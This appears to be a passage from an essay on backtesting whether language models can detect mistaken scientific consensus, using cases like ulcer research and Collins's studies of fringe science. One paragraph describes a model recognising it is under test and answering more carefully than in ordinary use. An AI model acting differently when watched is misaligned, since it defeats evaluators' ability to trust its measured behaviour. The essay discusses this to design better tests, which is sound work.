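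A model without this knowledge might mistake a settled controversy for an open one. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki urged members of South Africa's parliament to read the large literature on the internet about the dangers of the AIDS drug AZT. By then, according to Collins, specialists had virtually no disagreement about giving it to pregnant women for short periods. A person who read only the papers could easily have thought that specialists still disagreed.

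However, the written record contains more of this knowledge than the argument implies. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists post their papers, uses a program to flag doubtful submissions for human moderators. Nautilus describes a program that counted a paper's meaningful words and compared them with those of papers the moderators had already classified. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) reports that arXiv's filters flagged 88 percent of the physics papers that moderators rejected over one year, excluding those the program could not process.

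The filters would also have flagged the paper in Collins's survey. But they passed a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, the founder of the field, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost nearly all support among specialists by about 1975.

A model that learned such cues would also copy the experts' mistakes. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, note that physics journals ignored or wrongly dismissed David Bohm's work on the foundations of quantum theory. In 1983, ulcer specialists also misjudged what deserved their attention.

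A backtest can partly measure how much the missing conversations matter, because a vintage model also lacks the conversations of its own period. If the model takes abandoned ideas seriously, it will raise false alarms on control cases such as Pauling's claims about vitamin C. If it raises few, the papers alone were probably enough for those cases. The controls should include ideas that specialists dropped without refuting them in print, since someone who knows only the papers is most likely to misjudge these.

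### New kinds of error and old stories

Today's mistaken consensuses may differ from past ones. Some journals now require researchers to register a trial's plan in advance, which should prevent some errors that a simple rule would have caught in older work. Experts also use AI models, so an expert panel and the model checking it may make the same mistake.

Suppose a set of rules catches 80 percent of the errors that come from badly controlled studies and 20 percent of all others. If badly controlled studies caused three-quarters of past errors, the rules will catch 65 percent in a backtest. If such studies cause only a quarter of today's errors, the rules will catch 35 percent of those. The tester can report a separate rate for each kind of flaw, so that users can adjust the total for a different mix. Nobody knows the mix among undiscovered errors, but a catch rate that falls from older reversals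 to recent ones would suggest that the backtest total may be too high for today's errors.

A modern model has also learned from many accounts of lone scientists who defied the experts and won. It may have learned the pattern in these stories instead of how to weigh evidence. Models have made this kind of mistake with famous puzzles. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box has an even chance of being alive. Collins and Thorne describe a version in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box, and GPT-4o still gave a 50 percent chance that it was alive.

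Collins and Thorne ran their own test in April 2025 with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses among three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. After the host reveals a goat in another box, switching gives the contestant a better chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried advised switching without considering that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did consider it. The dead cat is the clearer mistake, because the Monty Hall question never states which prize the contestant wants. These models are also old by now.

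To look for the same weakness in a model's medical judgment, a tester could present the same invented evidence in two ways. One version describes a young doctor who tests a theory on himself and keeps having his papers rejected by journals. The other describes a hospital committee that proposes the same theory and reports the same figures. If the model gives the theory a higher probability in the first version, it is responding to the story. A vintage model could have this weakness too, since Galileo's story was well known long before 1930.

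A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, because few doctors today would ask about the acid theory and attach only papers from before 1981. It might then answer more carefully than it does in ordinary use, or guess that the theory was later rejected. The tester could present the same material as a routine request, such as summarising the evidence for a guideline, and see whether the answer changes. Questions about current disputes are harder to recognise as tests because people ask them anyway, but grading the answers may take years. Talkie is less likely to recognise a test, since text from before 1931 doesn't describe tests of language models, though its fine-tuning used modern models. The newer model that people want to trust doesn't have this advantage.

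### What a failure would mean

A model is automatically deferring to experts if it flags almost nothing, however weak the evidence, and automatically disagreeing with them if it flags control cases as often as reversals. Either result would be a good reason not to rely on that model in a dispute with experts, at least with the same instructions.

Instructions can greatly affect whether a model follows mainstream science. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, expect models to repeat mainstream science most of the time, because mainstream writing on technical subjects dominates the internet. They made two customised versions of ChatGPT, gave each ten fringe physics papers on one topic, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative. One topic was the fine structure constant, a basic number in physics. Two experts scored ordinary ChatGPT's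 answers on this topic between 6 and 10 out of 10, and the customised version's answers mostly 0 or 1. Because the same underlying model could follow either the mainstream or the fringe, a tester should vary the instructions before treating deference as a fixed trait.

A failure also reveals little unless the model was able to read the evidence. Suppose a tester thinks a set of rules is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A capable model would fail 20 percent of the time with sound rules and 80 percent of the time with unsound ones, so a failure lowers the chance that the rules are sound from 50 to 20 percent. A weak model would fail 95 percent of the time with sound rules and 99 percent of the time with unsound ones, so its failure lowers the chance only to 49 percent.

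The tester can check whether a model understands the papers by asking about them before asking about the consensus. If the model can't explain why the stain in Palmer's 1954 study mattered, it may have failed to question the textbooks only because it read the study poorly. If it explains the problem correctly and still gives a 99 percent chance that the stomach is sterile, it understood the evidence but gave it too little weight. A newer model that reads better could still make that mistake.
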